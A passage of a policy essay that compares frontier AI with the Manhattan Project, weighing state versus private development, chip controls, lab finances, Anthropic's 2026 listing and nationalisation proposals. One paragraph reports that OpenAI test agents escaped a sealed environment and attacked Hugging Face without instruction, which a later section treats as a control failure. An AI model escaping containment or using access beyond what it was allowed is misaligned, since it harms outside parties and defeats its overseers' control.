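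Neither condition held for AI in 2026. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its release in 2022 and 100 million within months. Wide demand gave AI companies bargaining power, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance showed. Gibbons recounts that Anthropic lost its contract and that the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a step the courts found unlawful. A bomb contractor that refused its only customer's terms would have had nobody else to sell to, but Anthropic had other customers and, according to Zvi's newsletter, was preparing to sell shares to the public that November.

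The historian Adam Tooze thinks this difference matters most. Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a Financial Times column published in Arabic by Al Bayan, calls the Manhattan Project the ideal case of state industrial policy run by experts. AI instead grew out of the technology behind search engines and advertising, when research spending had moved from the public sector to the private. Technology companies first funded it with their own cash and later turned to Wall Street. The leading figures are therefore businessmen with large conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential risk, people suspect them of seeking rules that would protect their market position.

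Tooze is persuasive about how AI came to be private, but an industry's origins don't determine who will run it later. Private companies built America's railways, but the federal government took them over in 1917 and ran them until 1920. The state had to create a nuclear industry because there was no market for one. It doesn't have to create an AI industry, since AI has a market, but it could still take the industry over.

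La Nación estimates that the AI industry spends the Manhattan Project's entire cost, adjusted for inflation, every 19 days. Martin and Halina's argument that only a wealthy state, probably at war, would spend on that scale has therefore turned out wrong.

### A scarce choke point

Making fissile material required enormous plants and yielded a physical product that inspectors could weigh and count. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of them, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the United States and its allies as the main or only producers of the best ones. This concentration is a good reason not to dismiss the nuclear comparison outright, and it distinguishes AI from electricity, which never had a stage of production that so few countries could master.

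Chips, however, are harder to control than fissile material. Nuclear materials are much easier to track than the components of AI, according to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a Foreign Affairs essay. Zvi relays allegations that companies smuggled billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China. La Nación cites a US government estimate that the best Chinese models are about nine months behind the frontier, despite years of export controls. Theft of model weights further weakens chip controls, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did, whereas each bomb needs its own fissile material.

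Chip supply was still a partial choke point in 2026, but it mostly affects how well a government can control AI. If officials can see where the chips go, they can license the buyers and leave the training to companies. The choke point could also weaken the case for a purely American project, because some of the chip industry is abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that allies could withhold their resources from such a project and put them into a joint one.

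### Secrecy that could be kept

Even the Manhattan Project's secrecy had limits. The physics was largely public, and The National Interest (2025) describes the bomb as the result of decades of open science shared with close allies, especially Britain. Scientists led by the physicist Leo Szilard had begun withholding sensitive results before the Army was involved, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). The Army mainly guarded the engineering. Soviet spies obtained some of it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

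Frontier labs also guard their engineering, above all their weights and training methods. But they earn money by letting outsiders use their models, and their researchers can leave for a competitor. A government could go further by classifying research, vetting staff and prosecuting leakers. So secrecy matters to who builds AI, but only if the secrets are decisive and companies cannot keep them. Aschenbrenner believes AGI secrets will deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber or the Columbia-class submarine. Tabarrok (2024) replies in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* that much of the supply chain for bombers and submarines is private and open.

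### One decisive system or "intelligence on tap"

Tabarrok accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises, including that investment will be enormous, that AGI will arrive and that it will matter to military competition, but he denies that a government takeover follows. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet there was never a Manhattan Project for electricity. Armies also need steel, explosives and computing, which governments mostly buy like anyone else. Governments can leave the early stages of production open because they guard the last few steps. A country with power stations and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the particular engineers and blueprints. Tabarrok regards nuclear weapons as an outlier because the government controlled so much of the supply chain.

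Tabarrok argues that AI will follow the nuclear case if AGI is a single system that can do any task on command. Governments would then fight hard to keep everyone else from getting it. But AGI may be "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of producers combine with their own tools and data. In that case, an army could buy the same model as a bank and keep only its own applications secret. Tabarrok's best evidence comes from Aschenbrenner himself. On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, a product that gave a model tools for acting on its own, solved 14 to 23%.

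His list of private technologies is slightly oversimplified, since the Defense Department paid for the network that became the internet, though never on anything like the scale or secrecy of the bomb project. A more serious problem is that a small company can build the surrounding tools cheaply in months, while training the model takes a vast number of chips. A rival that stole the weights would have the expensive part and could build the rest itself.

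The models have also changed since 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sealed computing environment. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. Nobody had told them to do this. Anthropic at first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model only with trusted organisations, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. A model like this needs much less added to it than GPT-4 did to become a weapon.

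So by 2026 frontier AI was a general-purpose product with some abilities that companies handled like weapons. This gives the government a reason to want a say, but people draw very different conclusions from it. The Commission wants to race, Ackerman wants to confiscate, and Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently. According to La Nación, they took the bill's penalties, which include 20 years in prison, from those for developing nuclear weapons without authorisation.

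### Gibbons on command, safety and the race

Gibbons accepts that AI may be as dangerous as its makers claim, and asks who restrains the people in charge. She compares a president's sole authority over nuclear weapons with a chief executive's power to release a model. The comparison fails because voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch, while AI executives answer to investors and have no democratic mandate. She concludes that oversight and regulation must apply to every company, which would not require the government to build anything.

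Gibbons discusses AI safety using the Pentagon's term *surety*, which means keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Armed forces guard these weapons, while AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. Gibbons considers the attack on Hugging Face a failure of surety. She wants stricter test environments, and thinks public safety may also require delayed releases and tight limits on AI that improves itself. She argues that if models threaten humanity's survival, they need the same surety as nuclear weapons, but she doubts this is possible.

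Her doubt bears more on who should build AI than the rest of her analysis does. If no company could sell a model widely and keep it under control, the case for commercial development would weaken, and a state custodian would look more attractive. But state custody has a mixed record. The Foreign Affairs essay describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and the United States sent fighters armed with nuclear weapons to escort it back.

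Gibbons's third subject is the project itself and the race that inspired it. She recalls that Albert Einstein later regretted signing the August 1939 letter, written by Szilard, that warned Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. The warning was reasonable, but the race hardly took place. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). The Army set up the Manhattan District two months later. Fear of a rival helps to explain why a government takes over, because it frees money and legal authority whether or not the rival is close. A forecast about AI therefore has to consider what officials believe about China as well as what China is doing.

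Unlike today's AI companies, Groves also had no domestic competitors. *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026) describes one race between the United States and China and another among about five American companies.

Martin and Halina find one strong similarity: the people who build the technology may have little say over how it is used. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to bomb cities without warning, but the petition never reached him. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI labs asked the government to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Their position was stronger in one respect, because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, who can delay his own company's models.

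### If reactors had been profitable in 1939

If General Electric and its rivals had already been running nuclear reactors and selling the electricity at a profit by 1939, would the government still have built the bomb itself?

If a nuclear power industry had already existed, the Army would not have had to create one to make plutonium. Power reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, so companies would already have had designs and trained operators. DuPont's doubtful engineers could have visited a working plant. The Army would still have needed special arrangements, because fuel that stays in a reactor long enough to generate power economically yields plutonium poorly suited to weapons. It could have paid companies to change the fuel more often, or ordered separate reactors from them.

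The later steps would probably have gone much as they did. Companies had no civilian reason to run a bomb laboratory, and the government was the only lawful buyer of bombs, so it would almost certainly have paid for the weapons work and owned it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 led to roughly this division. Secrecy would have been weaker, though, because Germany would also have known that reactors worked.

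With reactors, a physical process separates the product from the weapon, because somebody has to dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium. The separation is less clear with AI. If Tabarrok is right, it consists of the secret tools and data that a defence agency adds. But if a model can carry out a serious cyberattack on request, only the lab's restrictions separate the product from the weapon, and someone who stole the weights could remove those restrictions. The government would then have a strong reason to guard the weights, or to keep the unrestricted version for itself, even though a company had trained the model to make money.

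### Apollo, electricity and aircraft

Other technologies make it possible to see which of the bomb's features went with a state project and which did not.

| Feature | Bomb | Apollo | Electricity | Military aircraft | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined finish line | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for each design | No |
| Single customer | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly | No |
| No civilian market at the start | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: civil aviation grew alongside | No |
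| Scarce choke point | Fissile material | None comparable | None comparable | Specialist skills and parts | Advanced chips, but leaky |
| Secrecy | Strong, with leaks | Largely open | Largely open | Strong for key parts | Partial |
| Weapon or product | Weapon | Neither | Product | Weapon | Product with some weapon-like abilities |
| Who built it | Contractors in government plants | Contractors under NASA's direction | Mostly private companies | Private companies under contract | Private companies |

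Apollo was a state project even though it involved no weapon, little secrecy and no scarce material. Like the Manhattan Project, it had a defined goal, a single customer and no market, and the Congressional Research Service found that its spending peaked at a similar share of GDP. Private companies build military aircraft, even though these are secret weapons with very few lawful buyers. These few cases suggest, but cannot prove, that the lack of a market did more than danger or secrecy to make the bomb a state project. AI, unlike either project, has a market. The AI Now Institute objects to the Apollo comparison on other grounds, arguing that AI's promoters use it, along with the Manhattan Project comparison, to make any restraint on companies look unpatriotic.

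*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats private AI development as a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, which all had heavy state involvement. Telecommunications is a weak example for the United States, where AT&T, a private company, ran most of the telephone network for decades under regulation.

Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid. The grid began in the private sector, spread piece by piece amid disputes over who should control it, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The comparison fits the way AI reached the market and the variety of its uses, but it fits the danger badly because, unlike a power station, an AI model can be stolen by copying a file.

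Aerospace is a closer comparison on security. The government vets the staff of private manufacturers, classifies the sensitive parts of their work and controls their exports. But a fighter and an airliner are different machines, so the government can restrict one and let the company sell the other freely. An AI lab, by contrast, can offer the same underlying model to a bank and to a military cyber unit, with different restrictions for each.

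## Why private investors pay for frontier AI

AI companies have a market for their products, but economists would still expect them to spend too little on research, for reasons Kenneth Arrow set out in 1962. Research produces knowledge, which is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge an idea without learning it and then no longer needs to pay for it. Competitors can often copy an idea cheaply. Research may also fail, and companies can rarely insure themselves against that. They therefore pass over projects that would benefit society but earn them too little, and the usual remedy is state funding.

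Economists use the term *appropriability* for the share of an invention's value that its developer can capture as profit. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the gains from innovation since the late 1940s. Most of the rest went to consumers. A low share can still be worth having if the innovation is valuable enough, since 2.2% of $1 trillion is $22 billion. But investors have put far more than that into AI, and several features of the technology help explain why.

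### Income between one model and the next

An AI lab can sell one model while it builds the next, so its investors can look at the sales before they commit more money.

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Much of the growth came from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and do office work. The cost of computing, both to train models and to run them for customers, rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Because revenue grew much faster, that cost fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

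Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash over the same six months. The company has spent little of its investors' money. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that it had raised about $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

In the next quarter, revenue rose another 47% to $16.96 billion, but Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million operating loss, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that a main cause was $5 billion of computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones.

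OpenAI depends much more on its investors. In the third quarter it had $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to an investor presentation reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). So it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cautions that the two labs have calculated revenue differently in the past.

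### What a forecast can cover

Investors in AI also had better guidance than usual about what their money would buy. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI measured how a language model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. The error was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times as much compute cut it by about 11%. The curve was smooth over a very wide range, so a lab could train small models cheaply and use them to estimate how well a large one would perform. This removed some of the risk that Arrow had in mind.

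However, the curve does not show how many people will pay for the model, and labs have to order computing capacity years before they find out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that if he planned for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt".

OpenAI's autumn was a milder example. Its annualized revenue (a yearly projection from current subscriptions and usage) was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. People familiar with the matter blamed mainly the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

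### Selling the use and keeping the model

An AI lab can sell a model's answers while keeping its weights and training methods secret, whereas a drug company has to publish its formula to patent it. Customers send requests to the lab's servers and can try the model as much as they like without learning how it works. This largely solves Arrow's problem, in which a buyer who inspects an idea before paying gets it for nothing.

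The protection is far from complete. Developers can train their own model on the answers of someone else's model, a practice called *distillation*, which gives them some of its abilities at much lower cost. Anthropic has been trying to limit this, although the developers who do it may also be paying customers.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. It adds that the best models behave much alike, and that open-source and Chinese developers, only a few months behind, give similar ones away. OpenAI's aggressive price cuts in 2026 are consistent with this. A lab's secrets therefore seem to protect its advantage for months, compared with twenty years for a patent. This gives the lab less time to earn back its costs, but investors keep paying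 for new models because a lab that stopped making them would soon be selling something customers could get elsewhere for little or nothing.

### Data centres with more than one possible tenant

Most of the money spent on AI buys chips, buildings and power equipment rather than knowledge. Arrow's argument barely applies to these, because the owner of a data centre can keep out anyone who doesn't pay.

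A data centre's owner can also rent it to a different customer, whereas Hanford's reactors would have been useless to anyone but the government. Anthropic, for example, rents capacity in the Colossus data centres from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models. According to InterCapital, it pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029 and that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Cloud companies also rent machines to thousands of ordinary businesses. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion.

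This makes a data centre a safer investment than a single model, but it is still risky. A landlord can replace a failed lab with another tenant. If demand for AI fell everywhere, though, many landlords would be looking for tenants at the same time, while their equipment lost value. Google told investors that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years.

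### The cash of the largest companies

*Capital expenditure* (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects four companies' own capex forecasts for 2026, as of late October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195 to $205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion for Meta. The total is $720 to $740 billion.

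For most of the boom, the large technology companies could pay for frontier AI from the profits of older businesses such as search, advertising and online shopping, so they did not have to persuade banks or new shareholders that AI would be profitable. They also had a defensive reason to invest, because AI could take customers away from those businesses. Google's search revenue is already growing more slowly as users read AI summaries and click on fewer links.

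By autumn 2026 this source of money had run short. In the first nine months of the year the four companies spent $496.7 billion on fixed assets and earned $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144.3 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the third quarter Google, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft still had cash left over. This was Meta's first quarterly shortfall since it went public in 2012.

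Shareholders reacted badly, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in a day. The companies have also turned to outside investors. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion. The four companies and Oracle had issued $218 billion of bonds by the end of September, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available. The largest companies can now expand at this pace only with money from lenders and investors.

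### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from public investors in its initial public offering, at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering was the largest IPO in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June.

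Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They later fell briefly below $83, but by 3 December they were 45% above the offer price. These swings suggest that investors disagreed widely about the company's worth, although enough of them wanted shares at the offer price to complete the sale.

Investors in Anthropic got very little control for their money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. So the public now helps to fund a frontier lab, as supporters of public shareholdings want, but has no real say in what it builds or releases.

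OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and it cut the target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

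The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's figures come from its filings, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from company statements and press reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
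| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Cash and similar assets, end of September | $131.8 billion | More than $130 billion |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | About $895 billion | About $750 billion by 2030 |
| Valuation | $1.1 trillion at the offer price, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still issue | $1.25 trillion |
| Public listing | 19 November 2026 | Delayed to 2027 |

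### The comparison with the Manhattan Project's budget

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak. Berg and Ho put the 2025 equivalent at $122 billion a year, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. The midpoint of the four companies' forecasts for 2026, $730 billion, is about 2.4% of that GDP, or six times the Manhattan Project's share.

The Congressional Research Service puts peak spending on the Apollo programme at about 0.4% of GDP too, while other estimates give 0.8%, which is closer to NASA's whole budget at the time. Even 0.8% of GDP would be $244 billion today, a third of the four companies' planned spending.

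The comparison overstates the companies' share in some ways, because their capex includes data centres outside the United States and spending on things other than AI. In the third quarter, for instance, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex. If only half of the four companies' total were for AI in the United States, it would still be 1.2% of GDP, three times the Manhattan Project's share. For the two shares to be equal, at 0.4%, five-sixths of the money would have to go abroad or to something other than AI. That is very unlikely, since Google alone describes the vast majority of its capex as technical infrastructure to support AI. The total also leaves out SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026.

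A bigger difficulty is that this comparison sets a whole industry's spending against that of a single programme. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter were about $21 billion, or $84 billion a year, and Anthropic's were about $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year. Each lab was therefore spending at between half and three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's rate, and much of that went on serving customers rather than building new models. No independent lab had quite reached the Manhattan Project's scale by late 2026, although both OpenAI and Anthropic could do so within a year or two if they kept growing.

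Federal spending is small by comparison. Schneier and Sanders put the government's research and development budget at about $200 billion across all fields, including medicine and weapons. Google alone plans to spend about as much on capital expenditure. The Senate draft's cap on Genesis Mission work is a better guide to what Congress will pay for AI. That cap is about $468 million, less than the $558 million a day that Google's capital expenditure averaged in the third quarter.

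### A prediction from 2020

Few people expected private money on this scale. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell that AGI had come within reach of a Manhattan-style project. They answered that it depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at once. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on a bomb and probably still not have had one by 1935, because nobody knew what the parts were. By 1942 physicists did know, so more money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas use "runway" for the equivalent stage in AI, when a state could sprint towards AGI.

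"Roadmap to a Roadmap", a 2020 paper, put the cost of a sprint at about $80 billion a year, based on its figure of 0.4% of GDP for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. It also defined a sprint more loosely, as a project ten to a hundred times larger than any existing one, and described this as "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". That was a reasonable view in 2020, when no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year and the computing for GPT-3, the most striking language model of the time, had cost an estimated $12 million.

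They were proved wrong about the sum of money within a few years. Amazon's capital expenditure for 2026 is nearly three times their $80 billion. They compared the cost with technology companies' research budgets, but a company can invest far more than that if it expects customers to rent what it builds. They also paid little attention to what a lab could earn before it reached AGI.

Another part of their argument has held up better. They expected Silicon Valley's wealthiest companies to invest far more if a lab made a convincing case that AGI was close. Investment did grow roughly as they expected, but useful products were enough to attract it. Their looser definition may also still hold. A project ten times the size of OpenAI would cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.8% of GDP. No single company could pay for that, and a government probably would only in something like a war.

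### Circular deals, losses and public support

Sceptics doubt that this is ordinary private investment. One suspicion is *circular financing*, in which a supplier invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on the supplier's products. In a closed circle, everyone's sales and valuations could rise even if no outside customer wanted the product. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Google has invested about $23 billion, and Anthropic will spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033. Alongside the public listing, six suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares.

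Anthropic's accounts do not support the strong version of this suspicion. Its operations generated cash in the first half of 2026, so it did not need its suppliers' investments to pay them. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with it. About 48% of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but these companies collect the money from outside customers and pass it on after taking a fee. Some of those customers may be start-ups that also depend on investors' money, and the published figures do not show how many.

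The circle is more worrying when it comes to Anthropic's future commitments. These total $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than a year's revenue. Tully calculates that contracts worth $441 billion cannot be cancelled, so Anthropic must pay whether or not it needs the capacity.

Borrowing makes the companies still more dependent on one another. In some deals, a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom promises to cover much of the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October. If Anthropic's growth stalled, the same few firms could lose money as its investors, suppliers and guarantors of the debt.

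Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of this was an accounting charge, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge comes mainly from *convertible notes*, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the right to its shares, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though the company pays out no cash.

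OpenAI loses far more than Anthropic on its operations. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which it paid to Microsoft, according to reported accounts summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Its operating loss of $20.92 billion was about a third of its net loss of $60.4 billion. Investors can sensibly fund operating losses while a company grows fast, but the company then depends on their continued confidence. The evidence that customers can support a frontier lab therefore comes mainly from less than a year of good results at Anthropic.

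Public support is modest next to the private sums. Since 2025, American tax law has let companies deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them. At the 21% corporate rate, a $1 billion purchase lowers that year's tax by $210 million, but the company gives up deductions in later years, so most of the benefit comes from paying tax later. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Neither measure comes close to explaining $730 billion of investment. Anthropic did not need official favour to raise its money, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

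OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee for the company's borrowing in November 2025 and withdrew the idea after criticism. Under a guarantee, lenders would charge less because taxpayers would bear the risk, while shareholders would keep the profits. Even an unspoken expectation of rescue could lower borrowing costs somewhat, and it would not appear in any budget.

### Should the government take over a lab that fails?

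Schneier, a security specialist, and his co-author Nathan Sanders think the US should prepare for OpenAI and Anthropic to collapse, and nationalize them if the markets reject them. Writing in August 2026, after a fall in technology shares, they argue that the companies may never earn a lasting profit because their models are short-lived and their competitors are cheap. They favour nationalization because millions of people find the products useful and the staff are very able.

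Supporters of nationalisation would split each AI company in two. A national laboratory overseen by Congress would develop the models, and the data centres would become regulated utilities, like local power or water companies. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and the government would not bail out investors. The public would get open models without advertising, and labs would stop duplicating each other's large training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, though none of them builds models as advanced as the leading American ones.

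This is Arrow's argument applied to a company in trouble. A lab can be worth far more to society than to its shareholders, because competition passes most of the value on to users. In that case, a falling share price is poor evidence that the work should stop, and the state has a good reason to pay for it. Schneier and Sanders are right on this point, whatever happens to the two companies.

Their condition had not been met by early December. Three months after they wrote, investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares, and even OpenAI was raising money at more than a trillion dollars. The proposal still matters for a later crash, but if open models only a few months behind are good enough to ruin the labs, users would lose little when the labs closed, and the government would be buying something that others give away. The case for buying is stronger if the frontier models are much better,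 but then customers would probably pay for them.

The cost would also be high. OpenAI's operating loss was running at more than $40 billion a year in late 2026, over a fifth of the federal research budget. A bankruptcy court could free a failed lab from many of its contracts, but someone would still have to pay for the computing needed to keep it at the frontier. Congress had just declined to give the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion.

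A failed lab would also have other buyers. Microsoft still earned more cash than it spent in the third quarter, and Google has its own models, chips and data centres. Either might take over the staff and the weights for a fraction of their former price, unless competition authorities objected. A crash could therefore leave fewer private companies in control of frontier AI without bringing it closer to public ownership. The government would have more reason to step in if the large companies were also in trouble, or if the most likely buyer of the weights were foreign.

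## Why the researchers work for companies and whether a state could recruit them

A government that bought a bankrupt frontier lab or seized a successful one would get its computers, code and model weights, but not necessarily its researchers, because an American employer cannot force people to keep working. Most leading labs are in California, which does not enforce *non-compete agreements* (contracts that stop people from joining a rival), so a researcher can leave one lab and start at another within days.

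### Skill that nobody writes down

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by doing and never fully write down. The US nuclear weapons programme once lost some of this knowledge. In the 2000s it needed more of a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish old warheads. Oak Ridge had made Fogbank in the 1980s, but it had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who knew it had left. A new plant struggled for years to make usable material before engineers discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers had never noticed.

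jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI lab, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that frontier AI depends on similar skill. Labs have no dependable method for making a better model. Researchers choose many of the settings for a training run by judgement, and a run can succeed or disappoint for reasons that take weeks to work out. The knowledge is also spread across specialists in fields such as model design and numerical stability, so a handful of people can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. In 2025 Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each, but by early 2026 it had not caught up.

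However, the history of xAI suggests that a newcomer with a lot of money and chips can hire enough people who have the essential knowledge. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and by March 2026 its best model ranked second on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI (2026) gives Anthropic's top model 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. On this scale, a 22-point gap means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Votes on everyday questions are a crude measure of research strength, but the four companies could hardly be so close if only one of them had the essential knowledge.

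A state would need chips as well as researchers. The most informative experiments for testing researchers' ideas can take thousands of processors. Someone who left a frontier lab for a federal laboratory would lose most of the computing power they needed to use their experience, unless Congress also paid for the chips.

### Company pay and federal pay

Most new AI specialists go to companies. In 2011, about 41% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 42% in universities. By 2022, industry's share had risen to 71% and universities' share had fallen to 20%, according to survey data in the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index. The government's share in 2021 was below 1%.

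The best-known AI researchers can earn far more at companies than on the federal pay scale. In 2025 Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times. That is $62.5 million a year, about 320 times the $195,200 maximum on the main federal pay scale that year. Few people get such offers, but the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average pay in shares at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, nearly eight times the federal maximum. The competition for staff continued in January 2026, when Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up they had helped to found less than a year earlier.

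Agencies can exceed the federal pay limit somewhat for a few critical posts, and a national project could avoid the federal pay scale altogether by hiring through a contractor, as the government does at Los Alamos. Congress would then have to defend multimillion-dollar salaries for public work.

Money may also matter less to the researchers a state would most want. jhallard writes that many core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the mission, their standing among colleagues and interesting problems. OpenAI attracted excellent researchers as a non-profit, when it could not offer them shares. A government with an important enough task might do the same.

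### What government hiring has achieved

Britain has had the most success in recruiting AI researchers. Its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, opened in November 2023 and advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, far above normal civil service pay. It recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. They test models from several competing labs, often before release, which few other jobs allow. A state can therefore recruit people to examine frontier models, but training one would require far more computing power and put the government in direct competition with the labs for staff.

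The American record is weaker. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 started an "AI talent surge" that brought more than 200 specialists into federal agencies within about a year. Many of them were still on probation in early 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of recent hires. In December 2025 the same administration announced the US Tech Force, which offers about 1,000 technologists two-year posts modernising government systems, at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. It mainly recruits people early in their careers. After the dismissals, a senior researcher might reasonably doubt that a federal AI job would last beyond the next election.

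### Citizenship and clearances

A secret project would have to exclude many of the people it needed. The research group MacroPolo found that, of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022, about 38% had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. These figures overstate the number of foreigners, since some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, but much of the field's talent comes from China, the country that an American project would be racing.

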